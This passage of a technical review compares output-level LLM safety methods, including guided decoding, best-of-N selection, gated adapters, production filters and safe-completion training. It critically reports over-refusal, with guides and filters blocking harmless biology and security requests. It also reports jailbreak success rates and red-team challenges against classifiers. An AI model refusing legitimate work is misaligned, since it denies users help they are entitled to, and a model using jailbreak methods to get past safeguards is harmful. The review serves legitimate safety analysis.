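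NGSD intervenes less often. Before answering, the base model rates the request's risk from 0 to 10, and the program sets $\alpha$ to 0.9 if the rating is above 5 and to 0.1 otherwise. At each token, the program measures how much the base model's and the guide's predictions differ and adds this to a running total that decays over time. When the total passes a threshold, the program mixes in the guide's probabilities for one token and resets the total. All other tokens come from the base model alone.

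On Llama, NGSD lost 2.7 points and Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding lost 12.4. Both methods used the same guide, trained in the same way, so the difference comes from how each one uses it. Shen and colleagues also tried fixed values of $\alpha$ without the risk rating, but none gave both high safety and high capability.

*EnchTable* compared SafeDecoding directly with training, using an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model specialised for programming. The model solved an average of 67.4% of the problems across two versions of a standard Python test, and SafeDecoding lowered this to 53.1%. *EnchTable* also trained the same model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better response in each of many pairs and lowers that of the worse one.

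| Method | Programming problems solved | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | 53.1% | 49.7% |
| DPO, all weights | 60.1% | 25.6% |
| DPO, low-rank adapter | 65.0% | 52.6% |

Training all the weights gave a model that was safer and better at programming than the one with SafeDecoding. The model with a low-rank adapter was about as unsafe as the one with SafeDecoding but kept nearly all of its programming ability. So here, the method that left the base model's weights alone reduced programming ability the most. This result comes from only one model. The paper also gives two figures for how often the untreated model was unsafe, 63% and 80%, so the size of each safety gain is uncertain, but the comparison between the methods doesn't depend on that figure.

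### Weak and over-cautious guides

A method that takes tokens from a second model can also pick up that model's weaknesses. Gan, Li and Luo (2026) tested this in *To Intervene or Not* for Nudging, a method in which a small chat model supplies words where a pretrained model is uncertain. They combined nine models in various pairs and ran the pairs on six benchmarks covering mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and safety.

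The choice of guide made a large difference. The pretrained Llama-3.1-8B solved 11% of 100 sampled grade-school problems by itself, 59% with a small Gemma model as its guide, and 27% with a small Qwen model. The fine-tuned version of the same Llama model solved 87%. In some pairings, guidance made the pretrained model worse, and pairs in which a Qwen model guided a larger Qwen model failed on all six benchmarks.

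Pairs of base and guide models did systematically worse when the guide supplied more than about 20% of the tokens, and the correlation was statistically significant on three of the six benchmarks. Gan and colleagues attribute this to a chain of errors. Positions where a large model is unsure are often hard for a small one too, so the guide may supply a wrong token, such as a plus sign where the problem needs a minus. The text then stops making sense, the base model becomes less certain, and the program uses the guide again.

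Gan and colleagues tested whether too much guidance was itself the cause by rejecting all further suggestions once the guide had supplied 15% of the tokens. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell in all four model pairs they tested, in one case from 67% to 58%. Heavy guidance therefore seems more likely to be a result of a poor match between the models than the cause of the problem. Their remedy, which averages the two models' probabilities according to how confident each one is, made little difference on the full test sets. An operator can still use the share of guided tokens as a warning sign, since a small sample of questions is enough to measure it.

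A base model also picks up over-refusal from the safety-trained model that guides it. AlignBeam mixes the guide's probabilities into the opening of an answer. With this method, the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B refused 22.3% of OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 11.0% without it. Chawla and colleagues varied the guide's weight in the mixture, and the rate stayed near 20% throughout, so an operator can't remove the problem by turning the guidance down. On XSTest, refusals rose from 5.6% to 40.0%. That figure may overstate the harm, because XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts as well as 250 safe ones, and some of the new refusals may have been correct.

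Accuracy on ordinary tasks hardly changed. A mathematics model went from 77.0% to 76.6% on GSM8K, and a medical model, whose accuracy was already low, went from 13.1% to 12.7% on medical exam questions. However, Chawla and colleagues measured accuracy with a version of the method that follows one candidate opening and uses less compute. They took their main safety results from the version that follows three, so the accuracy and safety figures come from slightly different systems.

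### Choosing the answer furthest from the original model

Selection methods might reduce capability less, because they return only answers the model wrote unaided. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, April 2026) measured how a safety rule for selection affects performance on ordinary tasks. The study used models trained with deliberative alignment, a kind of fine-tuning that teaches a model to reason about safety before it answers. In this method, a strong reasoning model, the teacher, receives a harmful or harmless request along with the relevant safety policy, and writes out its reasoning and a reply. A filter removes unsafe replies. A weaker student model then learns to produce the reasoning and reply from the request without the policy.

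The researchers used seven teachers and six students, the largest with 14 billion parameters. The trained students still gave some unsafe answers, but not consistently. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had led to an unsafe answer on a single try got safe answers more than half the time. By the best-of-N formula, a reliable judge choosing among eight such answers would almost always find a safe one.

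Instead of training a judge, Pathmanathan and Huang looked for a signal in the models themselves. They compared each trained student with its original, the same model before deliberative alignment, and found that unsafe answers lay closer to the original. One measure was the average KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities over the text, which was lower for unsafe answers. A clearer signal came from the activations. They fed the request and answer to both models, took the activations $h$ at the final token in one of the middle layers, and computed the cosine similarity:

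$$\mathrm{sim}(y)=\frac{h_{\text{trained}}\cdot h_{\text{original}}}{\|h_{\text{trained}}\|\,\|h_{\text{original}}\|}$$

A similarity near one means the two models represent the answer in nearly the same way. Unsafe answers tended to have higher similarity, as if the student had reverted to its earlier behavior. The method therefore draws eight answers and returns the one with the lowest similarity.

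The table gives the average change relative to drawing a single answer. The safety columns cover three sets of harmful requests, and negative numbers there mean fewer successful attacks.

| Rule for choosing among eight answers | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest similarity to the original (layer 12) | −28.2% | −31.3% | −35.4% | −7.6% | −11.4% |
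| Highest KL divergence from the original | −19.1% | −17.0% | −31.9% | −29.8% | −36.4% |
| Most probable per token | +26.2% | +31.8% | +8.0% | +5.1% | +1.7% |
| Random | +1.5% | −0.3% | +2.6% | −1.6% | −1.0% |

These are all relative changes. If a student solved 60% of the mathematics problems with single answers, a drop of 7.6% would leave it at about 55%. Pathmanathan and Huang call the loss "minimal", which is generous for a rule that lowers a model's general knowledge score by a tenth. The KL rule is much worse, because it lowers both scores by about a third and improves safety less.

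Choosing at random among the eight answers changed little, so the loss comes from the rule rather than from sampling. This is probably because much of a student's mathematical ability was there before the safety training. A correct solution may therefore look much like what the original model would have written, which makes it less likely to be chosen under a rule that favors unfamiliar answers. The rule also applies to every request, even when all eight answers are harmless and there is no safety reason to choose between them.

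The third row of the table suggests that sharpening a model's own preferences would not make it safer, at least for these models. Choosing the answer to which the trained student gave the highest probability per token improved mathematics accuracy slightly but made attacks more successful. Choosing by a related measure of the student's confidence in its answer was worse still, raising attack success by 46% to 87%.

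After a further stage of reinforcement learning, choosing by similarity still cut attack success by 22% to 48%, but it lowered scores by 5.3% on GSM8K and 9.7% on MMLU. In models that had only had ordinary instruction tuning, it changed attack success by less than 3% on each test. It also gave little protection against an attacker who keeps rewording the request in response to the model's answers. Such attacks succeeded against one trained student 68% of the time without choosing by similarity and 66% with it, and against another 18% of the time in both cases.

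The results also depend on the choice of layer. When the researchers picked the best layer for each model on each test, attack success fell further and both capability scores rose, by 7.8% and 17.6%. An operator could not do this without knowing the test results in advance, so these figures are an upper limit. They suggest that the capability loss comes from a crude score and that a better score might avoid it.

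### One adapter, gated and always on

If capability losses come from intervening on harmless requests, the same intervention should cause smaller losses when it runs only on risky ones. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this almost directly on Qwen3.5-9B, a chat model that takes both images and text. The researchers trained a low-rank adapter to turn the beginning of an unsafe answer into a safe one, and a small classifier to recognise when an answer is about to become unsafe. The classifier reads the activations at each token the model writes. If it gives a probability above 0.8 that the answer is turning unsafe, the program switches on the adapter for the next eight tokens, and for longer if the classifier flags the answer again.

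*SafeRI* trains both parts it adds, the classifier with about 8,000 parameters and the adapter with about six million, and freezes only the original weights. While the adapter is on, it changes how the model computes its probabilities, so *SafeRI* is not an output-level method. It is better described as fine-tuning that applies only to some tokens. When the adapter is off, the next-token probabilities are exactly those of the original model given the same text.

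Ma and colleagues compared this with keeping the adapter on all the time, with DPO, and with three published defences that act at inference time. The safety score averages five tests, and the general score averages three tests of image and text understanding. Higher is better in both columns.

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Safety | General |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 86.6 | 67.9 |
| Gated adapter (*SafeRI*) | 88.9 | 67.6 |
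| Same adapter, always on | 89.4 | 60.4 |
| DPO | 88.9 | 45.0 |
| SafeProbing | 88.1 | 57.2 |
| DTR | 86.1 | 66.1 |
| IMMUNE | 82.3 | 61.9 |

The gated and always-on versions have the same weights and differ only in when the adapter runs. General ability fell by 7.4 points with the adapter always on and by 0.2 points with it gated, a drop smaller than the variation between training runs. The always-on version was only half a point safer. It also scored 9.2 points lower than the gated one on XSTest, which penalises needless refusals as well as unsafe answers.

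In the other defences, working at inference time did little to protect general ability. SafeProbing, which checks for danger during decoding, reduced it by 10.6 points, more than the always-on adapter did. IMMUNE, which adjusts decoding to favour safe responses, reduced it by 5.9 points and made the model less safe on average.

The 23-point loss from DPO is far larger than careful safety training usually causes, so it probably reflects this particular training recipe. The comparison is therefore not a good measure of preference training in general.

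The gated version also did less well on some other models. A four-billion-parameter model from the same family lost 1.5 points of general ability. On an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, the gated adapter lowered general ability by half a point and raised safety by only 0.8 points, while DPO raised safety by 3.3. Ma and colleagues chose the threshold and the eight-token window by comparing scores on many of the same tests they report, which probably inflates the method's scores a little. With a window of four tokens instead of eight, general ability fell to 65.0.

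### Why selectivity matters more than the weights

These results have a common explanation. Suppose a safety method acts on a fraction $f$ of harmless requests, and lowers the average score by $d$ on those where it acts. The loss on harmless requests as a whole is then

$$\text{loss}=f\times d$$

The formula applies wherever the change happens. A fine-tuned model, a decoding rule and a selection rule that act on every request all have $f=1$, so the user experiences the full loss $d$. If a method acts on only 3% of harmless requests, the loss is 3% of $d$. The *SafeRI* figures suggest a similar rate, since 0.2 is about 3% of 7.4, but this estimate is rough because the adapter often runs for only part of an answer.

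The formula also explains the GSM8K results. SafeDecoding and NGSD both mix in a safety-trained model's probabilities, but NGSD seldom does so on arithmetic. The same reasoning applies to training, where a model shown harmless requests as well as harmful ones can learn to change its behaviour only where needed. The fine-tuned models that lost the least capability came from recipes that protected other abilities in this or a similar way.

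A gate does not by itself make a method selective. The logit adapter in Sun's study had a gate that was supposed to open only where the model risked an error, but it was nearly always fully open, averaging 0.997 on a scale from 0 to 1. The adapter changed 15.3% of the model's tokens, and more than half of those were function words such as "the" and "of", which carry no facts. Nudging is selective, but it intervenes where the model is uncertain, and a model can be uncertain about a step in arithmetic as easily as about a dangerous request.

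A gate that responds to danger still has to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones that resemble them. Arithmetic is an easy case because it does not resemble a dangerous request. Shen and colleagues also tested FalseReject, a set of harmless requests worded to look malicious. Qwen3-8B gave acceptable answers to 60.0% of them without any defence, 49.9% with SafeDecoding and 45.1% with NGSD. NGSD's gate had preserved all of the model's mathematics performance, but it did not prevent this drop. On Vicuna, NGSD scored 65.0%, which was higher than SafeDecoding's 49.9% but lower than the undefended model's 79.2%.

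Mathematics and coding tests can therefore show almost no loss of capability from a gated method, even when it does reduce capability on other kinds of requests. A nurse asking about lethal doses or a security researcher asking about malware will trigger the gate far more often than a student with a word problem. For the nurse and the researcher, $f$ may be close to one even if its average over all requests is tiny.

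### Computation and delay

Output-level methods also use computation that could have gone into answering the request. Pathmanathan and Huang's rule generates eight answers and runs each one through two models to compare the models' activations. AlignBeam and proxy-tuning have the overheads described earlier.

Gating doesn't always save this computation. NGSD has to run its guide at every token to measure disagreement, even when it never intervenes. It does less work than Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding after the two models have produced their probabilities. On 50 requests, half of them harmful, this later step took 5.5 seconds with NGSD and 31.6 seconds with the other method, but the overall speeds were close, at 17.8 and 17.0 tokens per second.

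*SafeRI*'s classifier needs less compute because it reads activations the model has already produced, but the average time per answer on 20 harmful requests still rose from 7.5 to 8.9 seconds. The always-on adapter averaged 5.0 seconds, mainly because its refusals were short. Ma and colleagues did not time harmless requests, where the adapter would usually stay off and the delay should be smaller.

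A less obvious drawback is the loss of speed-ups that operators already use. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which is much faster than generating them one by one. The speed-up depends on how often the large model accepts the proposed tokens. If the draft model proposes five tokens and each has a 90% chance of acceptance, each pass of the large model yields about 4.7 tokens on average. At 60%, it yields about 2.4. A safety method that changes the large model's probabilities makes it reject proposed tokens more often, which slows down every answer, including harmless ones.

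Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeSpec* that many decoding-time defences cancel the benefit of speculative decoding, either in this way or through the extra computation they need. In their alternative, the draft model writes a whole step of reasoning at a time. The large model scores the step for quality, and a small trained classifier attached to the large model scores it for safety during the same pass. If the step looks unsafe, the program deletes it, inserts a reminder to consider whether the text is harmful, samples several new versions from the draft model and keeps the safest.

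The extra sampling happens only after a warning, so the same formula gives both the added time and the lost capability. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Xu and colleagues reduced attack success by 15% and still answered harmless requests 2.06 times as fast as ordinary decoding. However, the draft model's text reaches the user whenever the large model gives it a high enough score, so even an answer that triggers no warning may differ from what the large model would have written alone.

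## Output filters in deployed systems

Most of the measurements so far come from laboratory tests on small models. Filters are an exception because large AI companies run them on live traffic and publish some of the results. Those results are the best available test of whether an output-level method can be selective enough to have almost no downside for users.

### How a filter changes the distribution

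For a given prompt, a filter divides the base model's possible responses into those that pass and those it blocks. Let $q$ be the total probability of the blocked ones. If the system shows a fixed message in place of a blocked response, every passing response keeps its old probability and the message gets $q$. If the system samples again until something passes, each passing response becomes more likely:

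$$p'(y)=\frac{p(y)}{1-q}$$

If the filter blocks a fraction $q$ of responses, resampling takes $1/(1-q)$ draws on average, as with rewind-and-repeat. If it blocks 20%, the average is 1.25 draws, and a passing response that had a probability of 6% now has 7.5%. If it blocks 99%, as it might when a compliant model receives a harmful request, the average is 100 draws.

Resampling also gives the filter more chances to make a mistake. Suppose 99% of a model's responses to some request are harmful and the filter misses one harmful response in twenty. If the system replaces blocked responses with a fixed message, the user sees a harmful answer about 5% of the time. If it resamples until a response passes, the user sees one about 83% of the time, because the harmful responses that get past the filter outnumber the safe ones by about five to one.

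The deployed systems described below stop the answer or hand the request to a weaker model. With a hand-off, the user gets the weaker model's answer with probability $q$. The system can therefore show text that the base model would not have written, as can a system with a fixed refusal. Many of these systems also screen the request itself, and if the screen blocks it, the output doesn't depend on the base model's distribution.

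### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described its filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). One classifier reads the user's prompt and another reads Claude's answer. Both learn from a "constitution", a list of rules that permits, for example, recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude used the rules to generate many example prompts and answers. The researchers then varied these by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They added a fixed set of harmless queries to reduce false alarms.

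On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. Compute rose by 23.7%, and refusals on ordinary user traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. The rise in refusals, equal to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, was not statistically significant.

An early prototype withstood an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts by human attackers, but it refused too many harmless queries to be practical. In a later public challenge, four participants got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them by using the same strategy for every question.

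### A cheap probe and a stronger classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a successor that replaces the two separate classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request, since an answer can look harmless until you know the question. Running this classifier on everything took 50% more compute than the old system, so the researchers put a check that uses much less compute in front of it.

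That check is a linear probe. As Claude writes each token, the probe takes the activations $h_t$ that the model has already computed, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds them up:

$$z_t = w\cdot h_t + b$$

A high score means the exchange looks harmful. The system averages the scores over recent tokens so one odd token does not set off an alarm. The probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters, compared with about eight billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

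If the averaged score passes a threshold, the system runs a classifier fine-tuned from a small Claude model and combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Only this combined score can block an escalated answer, so the probe can raise many false alarms without users noticing. The probe reads the activations but does not change them, so the system is still an output-level method, unlike activation steering.

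Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month in a shadow deployment, scoring live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage flagged about one in 110 of the exchanges that reached it. Anthropic reports in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that guarding Claude Opus 4.0 with the system adds roughly 1% to compute. Human testers made 198,000 attempts to break it and found one serious vulnerability, which did not work on every target question.

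Cunningham and colleagues found that the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the new system's 0.05% is a drop of about a third. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the earlier 0.38%, but that figure is not directly comparable because it was a statistically uncertain rise in Claude's refusals in a small sample. A two-stage version without the probe refused even less, at 0.036%. The probe mainly made the system more robust and let it use less compute, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

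Even if every flagged request were harmless and every block made an answer worthless, a rate of 0.05% would still mean a far smaller average loss than SafeDecoding's in mathematics.

### Stricter filters on stronger models

Filters on the most capable models of 2026 interrupted users far more often. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because its tests suggested that the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's own apps sent flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* says that the API refused flagged requests unless the customer had turned on this fallback. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* reports Anthropic's early figure that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

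Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution to specify in more detail which harmless uses to allow, and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research.

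Some of these false positives are deliberate. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that its cybersecurity classifiers block to miss fewer dangerous ones. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions for the less capable Opus 5 than for Fable 5. A filter's refusal rate therefore reflects how much risk a company will accept from a particular model, as well as how good the classifier is.

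The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar two-stage design at OpenAI. A fast classifier first picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a second model reasons about whether a response breaks the rules. On the larger GPT-5.6 models, classifiers that read activations can also pause an answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. On deliberately difficult test sets, the system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases. The cybersecurity safeguards for the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. This also affects harmless users, so OpenAI lets them retry a prompt on a less capable model.

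OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the next flagship model, includes a test in which SecureBio, an outside group, evaluated the model and its safeguards together.

| System | Harmful biology requests refused | Benign biology requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

Astra's safeguards refused more harmful requests, but refusals of benign ones also rose from 1% to 4.7%. These figures include refusals by the model itself as well as by the filter.

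Harmful requests are rare in real use, so refusing even 4.7% of harmless requests can mean that most refused requests are harmless. If ten in every 10,000 biology requests were harmful and SecureBio's rates held, the system would refuse about eight harmful requests and 470 harmless ones. Before the release, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards would create more friction than it ultimately intended and might interrupt legitimate work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

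### What the averages hide

Production figures come from actual users, and the samples can be large enough to measure a rate as low as one in 2,000. But the companies choose what to count, and their measures are hard to compare. A session can contain many requests, so 5% of sessions can't be compared directly with 0.05% of requests. If every session had 20 requests and fallbacks occurred at random, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. An 85% reduction is also hard to interpret without the starting rate.

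As with gated methods, a low average can hide a total loss for a small group. If one request in 2,000 came from a virologist, a filter could block all of those requests and no others, and its refusal rate would be only 0.05%.

Independent testing suggests that losses are this uneven. In a small test by someone who goes by seconds0, Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions. They blocked every question in high-school biology and 73% of those in virology, but none in mathematics or philosophy. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

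*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the agent software that runs it on 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 fictional tasks that hid a real hazard in the attached data. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. With GPT-5.5, the provider's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined 4%.

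This is probably because the filters respond to wording. A routine task may mention a pathogen or toxin, while a dangerous protein in an attached file has no suspicious words around it. Wintermute and colleagues often include such terms in their routine tasks, so their refusal rates are probably higher than a typical biologist would see. They also don't count every refusal of a routine task as a mistake, since some of the work could be misused.

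Weidener and Brkić (2026) found in *RefusalBench* that 19 models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the same set of biology prompts. Of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same reason code. They attribute this to how users access the models rather than to the weights. If they are right, the models still have much of the capability that biologists lose access to.

The apparent size of the loss also depends on the comparison. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that the realistic alternative to a filtered Fable 5 was using Opus for everything, not using Fable 5 without filters. On that view, someone whose requests fall back to Opus 5% of the time still gains on the other 95%. Anthropic makes a similar case, estimating that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The argument is convincing for most users,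 but a virologist whose requests nearly all fall back gains almost nothing from the stronger model.

### What a filter leaves unchanged

A model keeps the knowledge that its output filters block. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that a security flaw is usable. With Daybreak Blue, an access programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. The programme may relax the model's trained refusals as well as its filters, so the filters may not explain the whole difference, but the model clearly had the ability. Similarly, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that without the safeguards on OpenAI's interface, the model occasionally gave potentially hazardous information, such as analysis of the pandemic potential of viral mutations.

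Output filters run separately from the model, so a company can give a trusted customer more access without training another model. A configuration error can also remove the filters' protection entirely. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026 because a setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Any refusals trained into the model's weights would still have applied.

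A filter also does not improve the answer to a request it blocks. When it blocks a nurse's question about lethal doses, the nurse gets a fixed message or a weaker model's reply, even if the best response would explain only the warning signs of an overdose. In Weidener and Brkić's study, nine of 18 leading models sometimes gave hedged but useful answers to requests that could serve good or harmful ends. A filter that can only pass or block cannot produce such an answer, but developers can train a model to give one.

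## Training a behaviour the base model does not produce

Best-of-N can return a careful partial answer to a nurse's question about lethal doses only if the model sometimes writes one. A developer who wants such answers should first measure how often the model already gives them. Best-of-N will usually be enough if the model does so once in ten tries, but if it does so once in a million, the developer has to change the prompt, add text from another source, or train the model.

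### Telling an absent behaviour from a rare one

Sampling can put an upper limit on how often a behaviour occurs, but it cannot show that the rate is zero. If the behaviour has probability $p$ on each draw, $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that many misses would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

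If a behaviour never appears in n independent samples, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After a thousand samples without the behaviour, its rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and it takes about three million to lower the limit to one in a million.

For many decisions, a loose upper limit on how often the base model produces the behaviour is enough. An operator who can draw at most 16 samples per request doesn't need to know whether the rate is one in a thousand or one in a billion. If it is below 0.3%, best-of-16 will find the behaviour at most 4.7% of the time, so a thousand samples without the behaviour are enough to rule out selection from 16.

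A developer who can see the model's token probabilities can also get a lower limit on how often the behaviour occurs, by writing one example of the wanted response and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Thirty tokens with a typical probability of 0.6 each give about one in 4.5 million. The behaviour is probably far more common than that, because other wordings count too. The two limits will often be very far apart.

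Both limits depend on the prompt. A thousand samples from one prompt don't measure the rate on other prompts. One sample from each of a thousand prompts limits the average rate, but about three in every thousand prompts of that kind could still produce the behaviour every time. Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3 model, which fully answered a request for details about igniting a firework composition when it was phrased like an engineering exercise, but refused a request for the same details that began "Tell me how to light".

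A fair test of whether a base model lacks a behaviour should use several wordings of the prompt, and prompts that contain good examples or a written policy. It should also turn off truncated sampling, which can exclude rare ways of starting a response. If the behaviour appears under a better prompt, the model could already produce it, but the ordinary prompt rarely elicited it.

The upper limit also depends on how many successes the judge misses. If the judge recognises only a fraction $s$ of the true successes, the limit becomes $3/(sn)$. If it misses half of them, the limit after a thousand apparent failures is 0.6%. False alarms are easier to deal with. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of failures will flag about ten responses in a thousand, few enough for a person to read. Finding the successes it missed would mean reading the other 990.

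### Why reinforcement learning stalls

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces, so it has the same difficulty as selection when successes are very rare. In reinforcement learning, this is called the cold-start problem. Suppose the model shows the wanted behaviour once in 100,000 responses and training draws 64 responses at a time. About one batch in 1,600 will contain a success, and the chance of getting at least one success in a thousand batches is only 47%. In a batch without a success, every response earns the same reward of zero, so the rewards give no information about how to adjust the weights.

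A small model of training shows how much it slows things down. Let one adjustable number $\theta$ set the behaviour's probability through $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, with a reward of 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning tries to raise the expected reward, which is $p$, while imitation tries to raise $\ln p$. Their slopes are

$$\frac{dp}{d\theta}=p(1-p),\qquad \frac{d\ln p}{d\theta}=1-p$$

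When the behaviour has probability $p = 1/100{,}000$, the gradient from imitation is 100,000 times as large as the gradient from reinforcement learning. The difference shrinks as the behaviour becomes more common, but raising its probability from one in 100,000 to one in two takes about 8,000 times as much training with reinforcement learning at the same step size. This calculation understates the training reinforcement learning needs, because it uses the exact average gradient and ignores the need to sample a success by chance.

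When a base model rarely produces the desired behaviour, errors by the judge that assigns rewards make training even harder. If the model succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts and the judge wrongly rewards one failure in a thousand, it will reward about a hundred failures for every success. Training will then mostly reinforce the kinds of failure that the judge scores as successes.

Partial credit helps, because a reward that rises in steps can lead the model from common responses towards rare ones. A short period of imitation before reinforcement learning also helps. If imitation raises the success rate from one in 100,000 to 5%, then 96% of batches contain a success and reinforcement learning can take over.

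Training also can't penalise unwanted behaviour that doesn't appear during training, even if it would appear later in use. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Its stated purpose is to identify which pressures favour misaligned traits, so that developers can address the cause.

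### Imitation followed by reinforcement

The simplest form of imitation trains a model on examples written by people or by another model. For example, a small Llama model learned from worked solutions to mark its answers with four hash symbols, which it almost certainly did rarely, if ever, before training. Safety behaviours are rarely so arbitrary, and developers often get examples of them in a different way.

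OpenAI's safe-completions are the best-documented attempt to train a model to give partial answers, which filters cannot give. OpenAI had trained earlier models such as o3 to either comply or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. That works badly for dual-use requests, which could serve good or harmful ends and which a model can often answer safely in general terms but not in detail. Yuan and colleagues based the rule on the content of the answer instead. Under the new policy, a model may give a broad overview of car thieves' methods, but nothing that would materially help someone steal a car. Stated intent still counts, so if someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should decline to give even general information.

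The training has two stages. The first builds on deliberative alignment, in which a reasoning model writes reasoning and answers with the safety policy in its prompt, a judge model approves some of them, and the model being trained learns to imitate those. The instruction accompanying the policy now allows three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safe partial answer, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative.

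Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Here $s$ measures how well the answer keeps to the policy, and $h$ measures how helpful it is. An answer can score high on $h$ by doing what the user asked or by helping in another way, such as suggesting a safer alternative. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a careful partial answer scores 0.6 and 1. The reward is the product of the two scores, so these answers earn 0, 0.1 and 0.6. If the reward were the sum, the dangerous answer would earn 1.0, nearly as much as the bare refusal's 1.1. With the product, helpfulness cannot make up for a severe violation. The scores are also graded, so a slightly better refusal earns slightly more, which eases the cold start.

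Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, one taught to refuse and one taught to give safe-completions. They sampled four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the rest, except that it gave slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests about wrongdoing. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful than the refusal model's on benign and dual-use prompts, and scored more than one point higher on a 1-to-4 helpfulness scale on malicious prompts.

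That last gain is less impressive than it sounds, because a model can gain a point on this scale by replacing a bare refusal, which scores 1, with a reply that offers only safety information, which scores 2. Human judgments are stronger evidence. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared 2,000 pairs of answers about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the other model's. They also found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs, and the other model's in 30%.

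GPT-5, which was trained with safe-completions, scored higher than o3 on safety, by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and ten on malicious ones. A model grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to biology questions as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the gap can't all be due to safe-completions.

None of these comparisons measures how often the model gave safe partial answers before either kind of training. The baseline is a model already trained to refuse, which would tend to make such answers rarer. The training examples suggest that the behaviour was not absent, because a reasoning model wrote them when the policy was in its prompt. The policy and the judge's decisions about which answers to keep came from outside the model. The study shows that training can make safe partial answers the usual response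 to an ordinary prompt, but not that training created them.

The missing number, how often the untrained model writes a good partial answer, would have been useful to anyone considering an output-level method instead. At a rate of 10%, best-of-16 scored by $h\cdot s$ would have at least one such answer to choose from about four times in five. At a rate of one in 100,000, the method would be useless without the policy in the prompt.

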